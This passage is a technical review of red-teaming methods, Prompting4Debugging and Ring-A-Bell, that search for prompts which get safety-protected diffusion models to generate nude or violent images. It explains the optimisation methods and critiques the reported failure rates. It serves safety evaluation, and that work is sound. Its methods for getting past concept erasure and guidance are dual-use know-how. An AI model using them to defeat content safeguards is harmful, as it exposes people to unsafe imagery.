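The loss uses the unconstrained model's prediction for one particular picture as its target and has no term for nudity, violence or any other category. The same program can therefore search for prompts that produce whatever that picture shows. Chin and colleagues also used it on models from which Gandikota and colleagues had erased cars and French horns.

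Zhang and colleagues describe an alternative in which an external image classifier scores the generated pictures to guide the search. This requires a good classifier for the unwanted concept, and the search may exploit the classifier's mistakes by finding pictures that score as unsafe but aren't. Prompting4Debugging doesn't use a classifier during the search, so it avoids this problem. It still needs a judge to select the starting prompts and to decide afterwards whether the new pictures are inappropriate, and the judge's errors can distort the reported failure rate.

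Any inappropriate picture would show that the protected model had failed, but the program looks for one resembling the original and may discard a prompt that produces a different unsafe picture. The squared error also covers the whole latent grid, so if the unwanted content fills only a small part of the picture, a candidate prompt can reduce the loss considerably by matching the background.

Noise predictions have remained a common way to score prompts. In *ReLAPSe* (2026), a language model writes candidate prompts, and the program scores each one by how well the image model predicts noise when given that prompt.

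### Searching among words

CLIP's vocabulary contains about 49,000 tokens, so there are roughly $10^{75}$ possible 16-token prompts, too many for any program to try. Gradients can guide the search, but the embeddings they produce almost never match real tokens, so nobody could type them.

The obvious solution, optimizing the embeddings freely and replacing each with its nearest token at the end, can fail badly. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed this for language models in *Prompt Waywardness*. They looked for continuous prompts that made GPT-2 perform a classification task but whose nearest tokens spelled out an unrelated text, using 62 such texts on five tasks. On average, the nearest tokens matched the chosen text almost completely, and accuracy was only about 2% or less below that of an unrestricted continuous prompt. One task had a looser match and did slightly worse. The nearest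 words to a continuous prompt may therefore have little to do with its effect.

Another option is to round to the nearest token after every update, but if the update is small, the nearest token is still the old one and the prompt doesn't change.

Chin and colleagues took their solution from PEZ, a method that Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) published in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*. It keeps a continuous copy of the prompt, $P^*_{\text{cont}}$, alongside the discrete one, $P^*_{\text{disc}}$, in which every embedding belongs to a real token. At each update the program projects the copy onto the nearest tokens, computes the gradient of the loss there, and applies that gradient to the copy:

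$$P^*_{\text{disc}} = \mathcal{F}(P^*_{\text{cont}}), \qquad P^*_{\text{cont}} \leftarrow P^*_{\text{cont}} - \gamma\,\nabla_{P^*_{\text{disc}}}\mathcal{L}$$

The projection $\mathcal{F}$ replaces each embedding with the nearest one in the vocabulary, and the learning rate $\gamma$ sets the size of each update. A tiny change to the copy usually leaves the nearest token unchanged, so the program can't compute a useful gradient through $\mathcal{F}$. It uses the gradient at the token instead.

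A small example shows the difference this makes. Suppose the prompt is one word long and the vocabulary has three words, each with an embedding of two numbers: "pond" at (0, 0), "lake" at (2, 0) and "ocean" at (2, 2). Let the loss be the squared distance from the point (2.2, 0.4) instead of the mismatch in predicted noise. "Lake" has a loss of 0.2, "ocean" 2.6 and "pond" 5.0. The search starts at "pond" with a learning rate of 0.1.

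The gradient at "pond" is (−4.4, −0.8), so the first update moves the embedding to (0.44, 0.08). A program that rounds after every update returns to "pond", computes the same gradient again and never leaves. PEZ keeps the progress in the continuous copy:

| Updates so far | Continuous copy | Nearest word | Loss at that word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | pond | 5.0 |
| 1 | (0.44, 0.08) | pond | 5.0 |
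| 2 | (0.88, 0.16) | pond | 5.0 |
| 3 | (1.32, 0.24) | lake | 0.2 |
| 12 | (1.68, 0.96) | lake | 0.2 |
| 13 | (1.72, 1.04) | ocean | 2.6 |
| 14 | (1.76, 0.72) | lake | 0.2 |

The search reaches the best word after three updates but doesn't stay there. "Lake" isn't exactly at the target, so its gradient keeps nudging the copy upwards until "ocean" becomes the nearest word. The larger gradient at "ocean" then moves the copy back. So the last prompt of a search isn't always the best, which is another reason for Chin and colleagues' regular checks.

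PEZ isn't guaranteed to find the best prompt, since it measures the gradient at one point and applies it at another. But it is simple and works well enough that *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses it as a baseline for classifying images.

### PEZ and textual inversion

PEZ had a different purpose. Given a picture, Wen and colleagues wanted a prompt that would produce similar ones. Their loss for this task was

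$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \mathcal{S}\big(f(P),\, g(x)\big)$$

where $f$ and $g$ are CLIP's text and image encoders and $\mathcal{S}$ is cosine similarity. No diffusion model takes part in the search, which makes it much cheaper. Williams and colleagues found, however, that a prompt can score well on this measure and still do a poor job of recreating the picture. Prompts from an ordinary image-captioning model often produced pictures closer to the original.

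This loss also doesn't depend on the safety mechanism, which is a drawback when testing a protected model. If the picture shows a nude figure, the search may settle on a plain description of one, the kind of prompt the mechanism is most likely to handle.

Textual inversion does use a diffusion model. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, wanted to let people generate new pictures of a specific thing, such as their own cat, from three to five photos of it. They invent a placeholder word and learn an embedding $v$ for it, leaving the model's weights unchanged:

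$$v_* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(y)) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

This is the model's usual training loss. The prompt $y$ is a neutral phrase such as "a photo of" followed by the placeholder, and $c(y)$ is its text condition. The learned embedding can then be used in other sentences, for example to put the cat on a beach. But because it is a vector rather than a word, using it requires access to the model's embeddings, which a user who can only type prompts doesn't have.

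Prompting4Debugging compares noise predictions like textual inversion and ends with real tokens like PEZ, but it uses a new target. Textual inversion tries to match $\epsilon$, the noise that the program actually added, which leads back to the exact pictures it started with. Prompting4Debugging instead matches the unconstrained model's prediction, which also reflects what the starting prompt would generally produce from that noisy grid.

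### Two ways to alter a prompt

The method has two variants. P4D-N writes a new prompt of $N$ tokens, 16 by default, starting from tokens drawn at random. P4D-K keeps the starting prompt and inserts a new token after every $K$ of its tokens, three by default. The program adjusts only the inserted tokens. In the layout on Chin and colleagues' conference slides, one new token also comes before the first word, so a harmless prompt would become:

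[new] a red kite [new] above the quiet [new] harbor at dawn

The average I2P prompt is 20 tokens long and would gain about seven. The tokenizer splits rare words into pieces, so an inserted token can land in the middle of a word.

According to the abstract, supposedly safe prompts "can actually be manipulated" to get past safety mechanisms. P4D-K does this literally, keeping every original token in the same order and adding new ones that turn a prompt the protected model handled safely into one it doesn't.

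P4D-N uses the starting prompt only to generate the picture and the target noise prediction, then builds a new prompt from random tokens. The two prompts may have no words in common, so "replaced" would describe the result better than "manipulated". Chin and colleagues found that the pictures from the old and new prompts resembled each other much more than the texts did. A success with P4D-N shows that some 16-token prompt gets the protected model to produce an unsafe picture, usually one like the original. It doesn't show that the original prompt was close to failing.

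Neither variant rewards readable text or penalizes explicit words. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts they found may be incoherent and may contain sensitive words related to the target, but they argue that a model which produces unsafe pictures has a problem regardless of how natural the prompt is. That argument is fair for mechanisms meant to stop the model from drawing a concept. But a separate prompt filter might block some of these prompts, and the search doesn't try to evade such filters.

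### What the method assumes

Prompting4Debugging needs white-box access to the protected model because it uses gradients from the noise predictor and the text encoder. Chin and colleagues argue that this requirement is reasonable because they built the tool for developers, who usually have full access to their own models. They aim to relax it in future work.

Prompting4Debugging needs a comparable unconstrained model, because its loss only makes sense if both models predict noise in the same kind of latent grid. Developers who add a safety mechanism to an existing model can use the original for comparison, but those who filtered the training data from the start may have no such model. By their description, Chin and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the unconstrained model but version 2.0 as the model with a negative prompt. The two versions had different training data and different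 text encoders, so the search had to overcome those differences as well as the negative prompt.

Prompting4Debugging needs a starting prompt already known to be unsafe. The unconstrained model must turn that prompt into an unwanted picture, or the search has nothing to match. Chin and colleagues also required that the protected model produce clean pictures from it. The search can find new wordings for the kinds of pictures that the starting prompts produce, but it can't look for harms those prompts don't cover. If I2P contains few prompts about fraud or political misinformation, a test that starts from I2P will cover those subjects just as thinly.

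## What "around half of the safe prompts" means

In the abstract of Prompting4Debugging, Chin and colleagues make the paper's best-known claim, that around half of the prompts that existing benchmarks had counted as safe can be altered to get past "many deployed safety mechanisms". This figure covers only the prompts that survived a filter, not all of I2P. Each search worked against one protected model at a time, so the result does not show that a typical altered prompt defeats several mechanisms at once.

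### The filter for ideal prompts

Before searching, Chin and colleagues removed prompts that produced an unsafe image on the protected model, because those failures were already known. They also removed prompts that produced only clean images on the unconstrained model, because these couldn't test the safety mechanism. The remaining prompts, which they call *ideal prompts*, produce unsafe images on the unconstrained model and clean ones on the protected model.

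Most of the experiments concern nudity and start from 854 I2P prompts. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay and Semantic-Preserving Prompt Rewriting* (2024), a follow-up by the same lead author, describes these as the prompts with a recorded nudity percentage above zero. A prompt therefore qualified if even one of the ten images that I2P's creators generated from it was flagged. Each protected model fails on different prompts, so each has its own set of ideal prompts.

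The table gives the failure rate among the ideal prompts. A starting prompt counts as a failure if either variant of the search, P4D-N or P4D-K, found a problematic prompt from it. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Protected model | Ideal prompts | Combined failure rate | Failures | Share of all 854 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) | 361 | 66.58% | about 240 | 28% |
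| Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), maximum | 204 | 52.66% | about 107 | 13% |
| SLD, strong | 112 | 55.29% | about 62 | 7% |
| Negative prompt | 209 | 40.98% | about 86 | 10% |

For I2P as a whole, they tested only SLD's maximum setting. In that test, 1,667 of the 4,703 prompts were ideal, and 40.93% of those (about 680) led to a failure.

### Half of which prompts

The four nudity tests together cover 886 pairs of a prompt and a protected model. About 495 of these pairs, or 56%, ended in failure, and this percentage best fits "around half". ESD supplies 41% of the pairs and has the highest failure rate. Without ESD, the pooled rate is 49%.

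The pooled rate means that when a protected model gives clean images for an I2P nudity prompt that makes the unconstrained model produce unsafe ones, this search has a slightly better than even chance of finding an unsafe alternative. The rate does not apply to the full list of 854 prompts. ESD's 240 failures are 28% of that list, and the average over the four models is 14.5%. The failures for I2P as a whole also come to 14.5% of the list.

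These lower figures help estimate how many extra failures a search adds to a benchmark result, but they leave out every prompt that made the protected model fail without being altered. The table allows a rough estimate of their number. ESD and both settings of SLD are versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Chin and colleagues compared them with the same unconstrained model. That model must have failed on at least 361 prompts, since that many were ideal for ESD. Only 204 were ideal for the maximum setting of SLD, so that setting must have failed on at least 157 prompts in their original form. For the strong setting, the minimum is 249.

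This changes the ranking of the three. A developer who compared only failure rates would rank ESD last because its rate is the highest, but ESD also withstood the most prompts. About 121 prompts that worked on the unconstrained model never worked on ESD, before or after the search, compared with 97 for SLD's maximum setting and 50 for its strong setting. ESD's failure rate is high partly because it had passed so many prompts to begin with, including the harder ones.

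The rate also depends on how long the search goes on. Chin and colleagues ran P4D-N with prompts of 8, 16 and 32 tokens. No length was consistently best, but each found different failures. If a starting prompt counts as failed when any of the three lengths worked, the rates are 78% for ESD, 66% and 78% for the two SLD settings, and 60% for the negative prompt, or about 71% of the 886 pairs overall. The "around half" figure comes from a more limited search, and a longer one would probably have found more.

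### Altering prompts at random

A change to a prompt can break a safety mechanism by accident. To find out how often this happens, Chin and colleagues tried three kinds of random change, without any optimization. They replaced the prompt with 16 random tokens, inserted a random token after every three tokens, or shuffled the words.

An earlier version of the paper gives the results as the classifiers counted them, before anyone had looked at the images. The table shows the share of ideal prompts that failed.

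| Change to the prompt | ESD | SLD maximum | SLD strong | Negative prompt | All of I2P, SLD maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens only | 1% | 11% | 13% | 4% | 17% |
| Random insertion | 17% | 28% | 26% | 16% | 23% |
| Shuffled words | 14% | 32% | 23% | 14% | 26% |
| P4D-N | 54% | 28% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| P4D-K | 50% | 42% | 38% | 22% | 28% |
| P4D-N and P4D-K combined | 70% | 57% | 56% | 44% | 45% |

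After people removed the false alarms, random insertion still worked on about 14% to 23% of the nudity prompts, and shuffling worked on 11% to 28%.

Against ESD, the search finds three times as many failures as any control, clearly more than chance would. The evidence is much weaker against the maximum setting of SLD, where shuffling the words did slightly better than P4D-N's much slower search. On I2P as a whole, the two searches and the two controls that keep the original words are within five percentage points of each other.

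The combined row makes the search look better than it would in an equal comparison, because it gives each starting prompt two chances to fail, while each control gives only one. If random insertion and shuffling had broken entirely different prompts, their combined rate on I2P as a whole would have been 49%, slightly above the search's 45%. Some of their failures must overlap, so the true combined rate is lower, but Chin and colleagues don't report it.

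The search also chooses among up to 60 pictures, while the controls got a single random change. A control that made 60 random changes and kept the picture closest to the original would separate the effect of the gradients from the effect of repeated tries, but the study didn't include one.

Chin and colleagues compared their search with Advprompt, a black-box method that doesn't use gradients. They adapted it to their protected models and made ten runs for each. P4D-N succeeded in nine runs against ESD, while Advprompt succeeded in one. P4D-N succeeded in eight and ten runs against the two SLD settings, compared with one and two for Advprompt. P4D-N succeeded in three runs against the negative prompt, and Advprompt in four. Ten runs are too few to conclude much from that last difference, but the others are clear. Advprompt was also much slower, taking three to five hours per prompt.

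### Would some of the prompts have failed anyway?

A prompt that produced three clean images may produce an unsafe one next time. Suppose a protected model produces an unsafe image from a certain prompt 5% of the time. The prompt has a 0.95³, or 86%, chance of passing a three-image test. If it passes, the unchanged prompt still has a 14% chance of failing a second three-image test.

A filter that keeps only prompts with clean results collects many such cases. Suppose 1,000 prompts are each tested with three images, and half the prompts never fail while the other half give an unsafe image 30% of the time. All 500 prompts that never fail pass the filter, and so do about 172 of the others. If these 672 prompts were tested again in the same way, about 113 would fail. A researcher who made harmless changes to them before the second test might report a 17% failure rate for a method that has no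 effect.

Combining two searches makes this worse because each starting prompt then leads to six new images. With six images, an average 13% chance of failure per image would be enough to produce a 56% failure rate by luck. A prompt with that chance would also have passed the original filter two times out of three.

The direct way to measure this effect is to generate new images from the original prompts with new seeds and count the failures. Chin and colleagues have no control that changes only the seed. They took the seeds from I2P, apparently for both the filter and the final test. Rerunning an unaltered prompt with the same seed would have reproduced the clean image. In their experiments, any luck would therefore come from the altered wording, which can change an image about as much as a new seed does.

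The 305 entries in the French horn prompt set are all the same sentence with different seeds, and only 200 of them passed the filter. The result depends heavily on the seed, so an "ideal prompt" is a combination of a prompt and a seed.

Random insertion and shuffling are a rough substitute for the missing control, since they change the image without steering it toward unsafe content. But they also change the prompt's meaning, which could make an unsafe image more or less likely than generating another image from the same prompt would. If they approximate the control well, chance could explain much of the result for SLD but only a small part of the result for ESD.

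Chin and colleagues' best reply is a test with new seeds. They took each problematic prompt the search had found, drew ten seeds the search hadn't used, and counted how many gave an unsafe image on the protected model. P4D-N's prompts averaged 7.4 unsafe images out of 10 on ESD, 9.6 and 9.8 on the maximum and strong settings of SLD, and 7.7 with the negative prompt. P4D-K's averages were between 7.3 and 9.6.

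These numbers are far too high for prompts that had failed by luck. A prompt that gives an unsafe image 74% of the time would pass a three-image filter less than 2% of the time, so most of the prompts the search produced were different from the starting prompts. The test doesn't show how much optimization contributed, though, because Chin and colleagues didn't repeat it for the prompts produced by random insertion or shuffling, which might have failed just as reliably.

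The follow-up, *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay and Semantic-Preserving Prompt Rewriting*, found much less reliable failures. It generated five images from each successful prompt, and for the older methods, including Prompting4Debugging, usually only one or two were harmful. That is a rate of 20% to 40%, compared with 73% to 98% in the seed test. A prompt in that lower range passes a three-image filter between 22% and 51% of the time, so luck could matter after all.

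Two differences between the tests could explain some of the gap. The follow-up used a stricter threshold for nudity, and it counted a prompt as successful only if its picture resembled the one the same protected model made from the original prompt. This rule puts Prompting4Debugging at a disadvantage because its prompts are designed to imitate the unconstrained model's unsafe picture instead. But neither difference obviously accounts for a gap this large, and repeating the seed test with people judging the images would be worthwhile.

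### What people saw in the flagged images

Chin and colleagues had people check every image the classifiers flagged as unsafe. For the nudity prompts from the search, between 1% and 8% of the flagged images were false alarms. False alarms were more common for the controls, at 11% to 19% for random insertion and 5% to 18% for shuffling. For prompts made only of random tokens, the range was 16% to 39%. In the French horn test, 96% of the horns the classifier detected in images from random tokens were false alarms.

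They attribute the difference to the unusual images that random tokens produce. The classifiers make more mistakes on these because they are unlike their training images. The search aims for images that resemble an actual unsafe image, and these are easier to classify. The automatic scores therefore favored the controls, and checking by hand widened the search's lead.

The published rates seem to come from multiplying each classifier rate by the share of flagged images that people confirmed. For P4D-N against ESD, the classifier rate was 54.29% and the false alarm rate 6.7%, and 54.29% × 0.933 gives the published 50.65%. That would be 182.9 of the 361 prompts, so it can't be an actual count. The method is imprecise because a prompt fails if any of its three images is unsafe, so a false alarm changes the result only if none of the prompt's other images is unsafe. The exact figure would require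 a prompt-by-prompt count, although with so few false alarms the search results can't be far off.

People looked only at flagged images, so the check can't reveal unsafe images that the classifiers missed. Such images may be among the uncounted failures and among the supposedly clean images that made a prompt "ideal".

For I2P as a whole, where Q16 was used to check for everything except nudity, people judged only 8% of the flagged images from the search and 14% of those from shuffled prompts to be false alarms. This is some evidence against the view in the original I2P study that most of the images still flagged at the maximum setting of SLD were classifier mistakes. Shuffled prompts at the same setting aren't the same test, but if that view were right, the false alarm rate would probably be far higher than 14%.

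### Prompts that work on several models

An altered prompt might exploit a quirk of one protected model, or it might work on many. To find out, Chin and colleagues tested the prompts found with each model on the other models. The table gives the results for P4D-N on nudity, and P4D-K had a similar pattern.

| Found on | ESD | SLD maximum | SLD strong | Negative prompt | Unconstrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
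| ESD | – | 95% | 97% | 62% | 81% |
| SLD maximum | 18% | – | 83% | 31% | 56% |
| SLD strong | 19% | 72% | – | 18% | 47% |
| Negative prompt | 41% | 71% | 71% | – | 90% |

Prompts that defeated ESD almost always defeated SLD too, but few of the prompts that defeated SLD also defeated ESD. This fits the earlier finding that SLD failed on many more unaltered prompts than ESD did. A tool that can defeat the more resistant model is likely to work on the weaker one.

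In the last column, roughly half of the prompts that produced unsafe images despite SLD produced none on the unconstrained model. This is puzzling because that model has no safety mechanism. The images may be borderline, so that a small change moves the classifier's score across the threshold. Steering away from an unwanted concept may also sometimes make an ambiguous image worse.

Chin and colleagues then pooled the prompts from all four models, 405 of them for P4D-N, and tested them on each model. ESD failed on 61%. But 196 of the prompts came from the search against ESD, so they were certain or nearly certain to work on it. Only about a quarter of the 209 prompts from the other three searches worked on ESD. The more informative result is that 37% of the P4D-N collection and 32% of the P4D-K collection worked on all four models. These prompts exploit a weakness the mechanisms share, and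 Chin and colleagues released them as a dataset for developers.

### Searching with the guidance switched off

Chin and colleagues ran the search against SLD and negative prompts with the guidance on and with it off, but always had it on for the final test. One would expect the search to do better with the guidance on, since it could then take the mechanism into account.

P4D generally found fewer failures with the guidance on than with it off. Against the maximum setting of SLD, turning the guidance off raised P4D-N's count from 57 to 90 out of 204 prompts. The count rose from 39 to 57 out of 112 against the strong setting, but only from 58 to 63 out of 209 against the negative prompt. P4D-K's count rose from 45 to 71 against the negative prompt and from 43 to 48 against the strong setting, and stayed at 86 against the maximum setting. A classifier identified the failures in all these counts.

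Chin and colleagues call this *information obfuscation*. They suggest that guidance restricts which prompts the search can explore, so a developer who tests the complete system finds few failures and gets a false sense of safety. The headline rates for SLD and the negative prompt come from searches with guidance on, so they are probably too low.

The search against SLD runs with the guidance off, so it only looks for other wordings that lead to the same picture. If many of these wordings still get past the guidance, the guidance probably depends heavily on how the user phrases a request. The large effect of shuffling the words also suggests this.

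The name alludes to a well-known result about image classifiers. Researchers can often make a classifier mislabel a photo by changing its pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. They find the change by following the gradient, which indicates how each pixel affects the classifier's error. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses that appeared to stop such attacks and had been accepted at a major machine learning conference. It found that seven worked by making the gradient useless. Some used operations that have no gradient, others added randomness, and others ran so many computations in a row that the gradient vanished or exploded. Small changes could still fool the classifier as easily as before, but the usual attack could no longer find them. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

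One of their warning signs is an attack that does worse with full access to the model than without it. An attacker with full access can do everything that one without it can, so a worse result means the search has probably got stuck, and its failure is no evidence that the model is safe. Prompting4Debugging shows this sign, since it did worse when it had information about the guidance than when it ignored it.

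The remedies are less alike. Athalye and colleagues ran each defense normally and used a smooth approximation of it only to compute the gradient. When they used the approximation in the forward pass too, the attack worked much less well or not at all. Chin and colleagues removed the guidance from both the forward pass and the gradient, and removing it helped. PEZ, the method they used to choose tokens, is a closer match, because its approximate gradient is a simple case of Athalye and colleagues' technique.

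### A simple defense

Chin and colleagues also tried to use the problematic prompts to protect a model. For each starting prompt, they took the prompts their earlier searches had found from it, added them to the model's negative prompt, and ran the search again.

With the guidance on during the search, the failure rate fell from 25% to 20% for P4D-N and from 20% to 10% for P4D-K. With the guidance off, it fell from 28% to 25% and from 32% to 23%. So the defense prevented between a tenth and a half of the failures.

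Even these modest gains come from a test that favored the defender, who knew which starting prompt the next search would use and what the last search had found from it. A real operator would need one negative prompt for all users and couldn't add hundreds of prompts to it. In most cases the new searches still found other problematic prompts, which is a difficulty for any defense that only lists known failures. Chin and colleagues present the test as a preliminary demonstration and recommend using the problematic prompts to train more robust models.

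### From a benchmark to its users

Athalye and colleagues point out that a single successful attack proves a defense can fail, while a defender has to show that no attack will succeed. Hundreds of successful attacks on four protected models therefore refute the idea that clean images on I2P prove a mechanism safe. The doubts about luck, thresholds and controls don't affect this conclusion. If many prompts would have failed on a second try, the benchmark is even less reliable than Chin and colleagues claim.

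The study can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users get unsafe images. Its starting prompts came from a list designed to be risky, and the filter kept only those that made the unconstrained model produce unsafe images. The altered prompts are also unlike anything people normally type. The follow-up measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability. The average was about 3,000 for the original I2P prompts, 11,000 for P4D-K and 38,000 for P4D-N.

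Someone who rewords a risky request without thinking about the safety mechanism is more like the controls than the search. If shuffling the words causes failures for 11% to 28% of the ideal nudity prompts, some ordinary rewordings will too. The comparison is loose, because people rarely shuffle words, but it's the closest the study comes to measuring accidental failures.

Someone who deliberately seeks unsafe images needs only one prompt that works, and doesn't care how it reads. Running the search requires the model's weights, but anyone can copy a prompt someone else has found, and the transfer tests suggest that it would often work on another model. Some prompts also worked on a commercial service in early 2024. But if guidance is the model's only protection, an attacker who has a copy of the model can remove the guidance, so the search is more useful to a developer who runs the model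 for others.

### The filter and the threshold in later work

*AutoPrompt* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trains a language model to write readable problematic prompts, adopts much of this test. It also starts with the I2P prompts that have a nudity percentage above zero and keeps those that the protected model handles safely. It makes three images per prompt and uses the same NudeNet threshold of 0.45, citing Chin and colleagues. But its description of the filter omits the other condition, that the unconstrained model must fail. Without that condition, the set can include prompts that rarely produce nudity on any model.

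Differences like this make the results hard to compare. Against the maximum setting of SLD, the combined failure rate of Prompting4Debugging is 53% in the original study and 62.5% in Liu and colleagues' test, even though they first filtered the prompts for banned words. It is 17% in the follow-up, which uses a stricter threshold and a rule about similar pictures. For ESD, the three figures are 67%, 41.5% and 33%. The measured success of the same search method against models of the same name therefore varies by a factor of about two for ESD and nearly four for SLD.

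Chin and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.45 to the single score from NudeNet's old classifier. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) also uses 0.45, to match earlier work, but applies it to the body-part scores of NudeNet 3.4. It flags an image if any of six parts exceeds 0.45, so the two thresholds are not equivalent.

Other papers have raised the threshold. The follow-up uses 0.8 because 0.5 had caused many false alarms, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) does the same for the same reason. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) uses 0.6 and counts only three types of exposed body part. It still includes Prompting4Debugging among its standard tests, and ESD fails 87% of the time on it.

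The judge's precision depends on how many unsafe images there are to find. If a mechanism works so well that almost none are left, nearly everything the judge still flags will be a mistake. Complaints about false alarms can therefore be right even though Chin and colleagues found that at most 8% of the flagged nudity images from their search were mistakes. In an extreme example from *VisualErase* (2026), which used a different search method, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases for the paper's new erasure method, but a stricter check for recognizable anatomy found nothing in any of them. NudeNet had flagged armor, puppets and men's bare chests. This means a threshold that worked for the weak mechanisms of 2023 can make a strong mechanism look much worse than it is.

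The prompts have also become a benchmark. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* and *Rethinking Negative Prompting* both include prompts from Prompting4Debugging in their nudity tests, alongside sets from other search methods. Reusing the prompts saves days of computing and lets researchers compare mechanisms on the same inputs. But the original searches targeted ESD, SLD and negative prompts. If a new mechanism produces clean images from these prompts, it has passed another fixed list, and a search targeting that mechanism might still find prompts that defeat it.

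## Ring-A-Bell: preparing the test without the model

Chin and colleagues had to repeat their search for every protected model, and each time they needed its weights. A month after their paper appeared, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues published *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, which describes a method that avoids both requirements. It generates the test prompts in advance using only a text encoder, such as CLIP's, and a tester can then run the same prompts on any number of models.

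### Matching two generation paths

The paper begins with a derivation for testers who do have the weights. Generation passes through a series of latent grids, from pure noise $z_T$ to the finished grid $z_0$. Suppose the unconstrained model produces an unwanted picture from the text condition $c$. Tsai and colleagues look for another condition, $\tilde c$, that makes the protected model about as likely to follow the same path:

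$$P_{\theta}(z_0,\dots,z_T \mid c) \approx P_{\theta'}(z_0,\dots,z_T \mid \tilde c)$$

They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average of $\log(P_\theta/P_{\theta'})$ over paths that the unconstrained model generates, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

Each grid depends only on the one before it, so the probability of a path is a product with one factor per step, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. In the original generation method of Ho and colleagues, each step draws the next grid from a bell curve. If two bell curves have the same width $\sigma$ and centers $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, their divergence is $\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$. From the same starting grid, the centers can differ only if the two models predict different noise. The total is therefore

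$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{z_t}\left[\,\big\lVert \rho\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,\tilde c,t)\big)\big\rVert^2\,\right]$$

where $\rho$ is a weight. Prompting4Debugging's loss is the same squared difference at a single step, so Tsai and colleagues call it a special case of theirs. The formulas bear this out, but drawing a new random step at every update approximates the whole sum with equal weights, so the practical difference may be small.

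The derivation also fills a gap in the justification for Prompting4Debugging by covering generation that adds fresh randomness. The earlier argument, that equal noise predictions give equal pictures, applies to generation without it.

Tsai and colleagues then set this loss aside, because it has the same requirements as Prompting4Debugging's and needs many samples for a good estimate.

### Adding a concept to a prompt

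Ring-A-Bell works with text alone. It starts from $N$ pairs of sentences that are nearly identical, except that one contains the concept and the other doesn't. The text encoder $f$ turns each sentence into numbers, and the average difference within the pairs represents the concept:

$$\hat c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(P_i^{\text{with}}) - f(P_i^{\text{without}})\right]$$

Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to any one sentence. The program adds this vector to the embedding of a starting prompt $P$, with a strength $\eta$, and searches for a prompt $\hat P$ of $K$ tokens whose embedding is as close as possible to the result:

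$$\min_{\hat P}\;\big\lVert f(\hat P) - \big(f(P) + \eta\,\hat c\big)\big\rVert^2$$

Take snow as the concept, and suppose the encoder gives only two numbers per text (CLIP's gives 77 × 768):

| Scene | With snow | Without snow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A village | (1.0, 2.6) | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.2, 2.2) |
| A road | (2.1, 1.9) | (2.3, 0.1) | (−0.2, 1.8) |
| A forest | (3.3, 2.5) | (3.0, 0.5) | (0.3, 2.0) |

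The average difference is (0.1, 2.0). If the starting prompt "a quiet harbor at dawn" is at (1.5, 0.3), adding the concept with a strength of 1.5 gives a target of (1.65, 3.3). The starting prompt has a squared distance of 9.0 from this target. Suppose "snow snow snow" is at (0.2, 3.4) and "white frost harbor winter" is at (1.7, 2.9). Their squared distances are 2.1 and 0.16, so the search selects the second prompt, which keeps the word "harbor" and doesn't contain the word "snow".

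The real search uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with random token sequences, keeps the ones closest to the target, and repeatedly recombines and changes them. It generates no pictures and uses no information about any safety mechanism, so it selects for prompts that express the concept strongly, whether or not they would get past a safety mechanism. The objective also doesn't penalize explicit words.

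### The test on eight models

Tsai and colleagues took their starting prompts from I2P. For nudity, they chose the 95 prompts with a recorded nudity percentage above 50. For violence, they chose 250 prompts labeled hard in I2P, with an inappropriateness percentage above 50 and a nudity percentage below 50. ChatGPT wrote the sentence pairs, 50 for nudity and 30 for violence.

Ring-A-Bell generated one image per prompt with a fixed seed. An image counted as nude if NudeNet detected any of four kinds of exposed body part, and as violent if Q16 classified it that way. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced a nude or violent image. "Any of three" means at least one of three searches with different settings produced such an image.

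| Model | Nudity, original prompts | Nudity, one search | Nudity, any of three | Violence, original prompts | Violence, one search | Violence, any of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 53 | 94 | 98 | 60 | 96 | 100 |
| ESD | 13 | 36 | 56 | 42 | 54 | 86 |
| SLD maximum | 2 | 42 | 58 | 16 | 19 | 40 |
| SLD strong | 13 | 61 | 86 | 21 | 50 | 80 |
| SLD medium | 31 | 92 | 100 | 34 | 76 | 97 |
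| Negative prompt | 4 | 35 | 49 | 28 | 80 | 95 |
| Concept Ablation | 59 | 89 | 97 | 62 | 98 | 100 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 38 | 68 | 95 | 50 | 80 | 99 |

Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that two other erasure methods, Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not, do not remove nudity or violence effectively in the first place. They also write that the search raises the success rate by more than 30% for most methods. With a single search, the increase exceeds 30 percentage points for six of the seven protected models for nudity, but only three for violence.

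The rate also rose sharply on the unconstrained model, which has no safety mechanism to bypass. The searched prompts evidently express the concept more strongly than the originals do, and this probably explains part of the increase on the protected models too. Dividing each protected model's rate by the unconstrained model's roughly corrects for this. For nudity, the ratio rises from 24% with the original prompts to 38% with the searched ones for ESD, and from 4% to 45% for SLD's maximum setting. For violence, it falls from 70% to 56% for ESD and from 26% to 20% for SLD. So only the nudity results are good evidence that the search finds weaknesses in these two mechanisms. Testing every model on plain, explicit requests, such as the sentences ChatGPT wrote, would have separated the effect of stronger prompts from the effect of exploiting such weaknesses.

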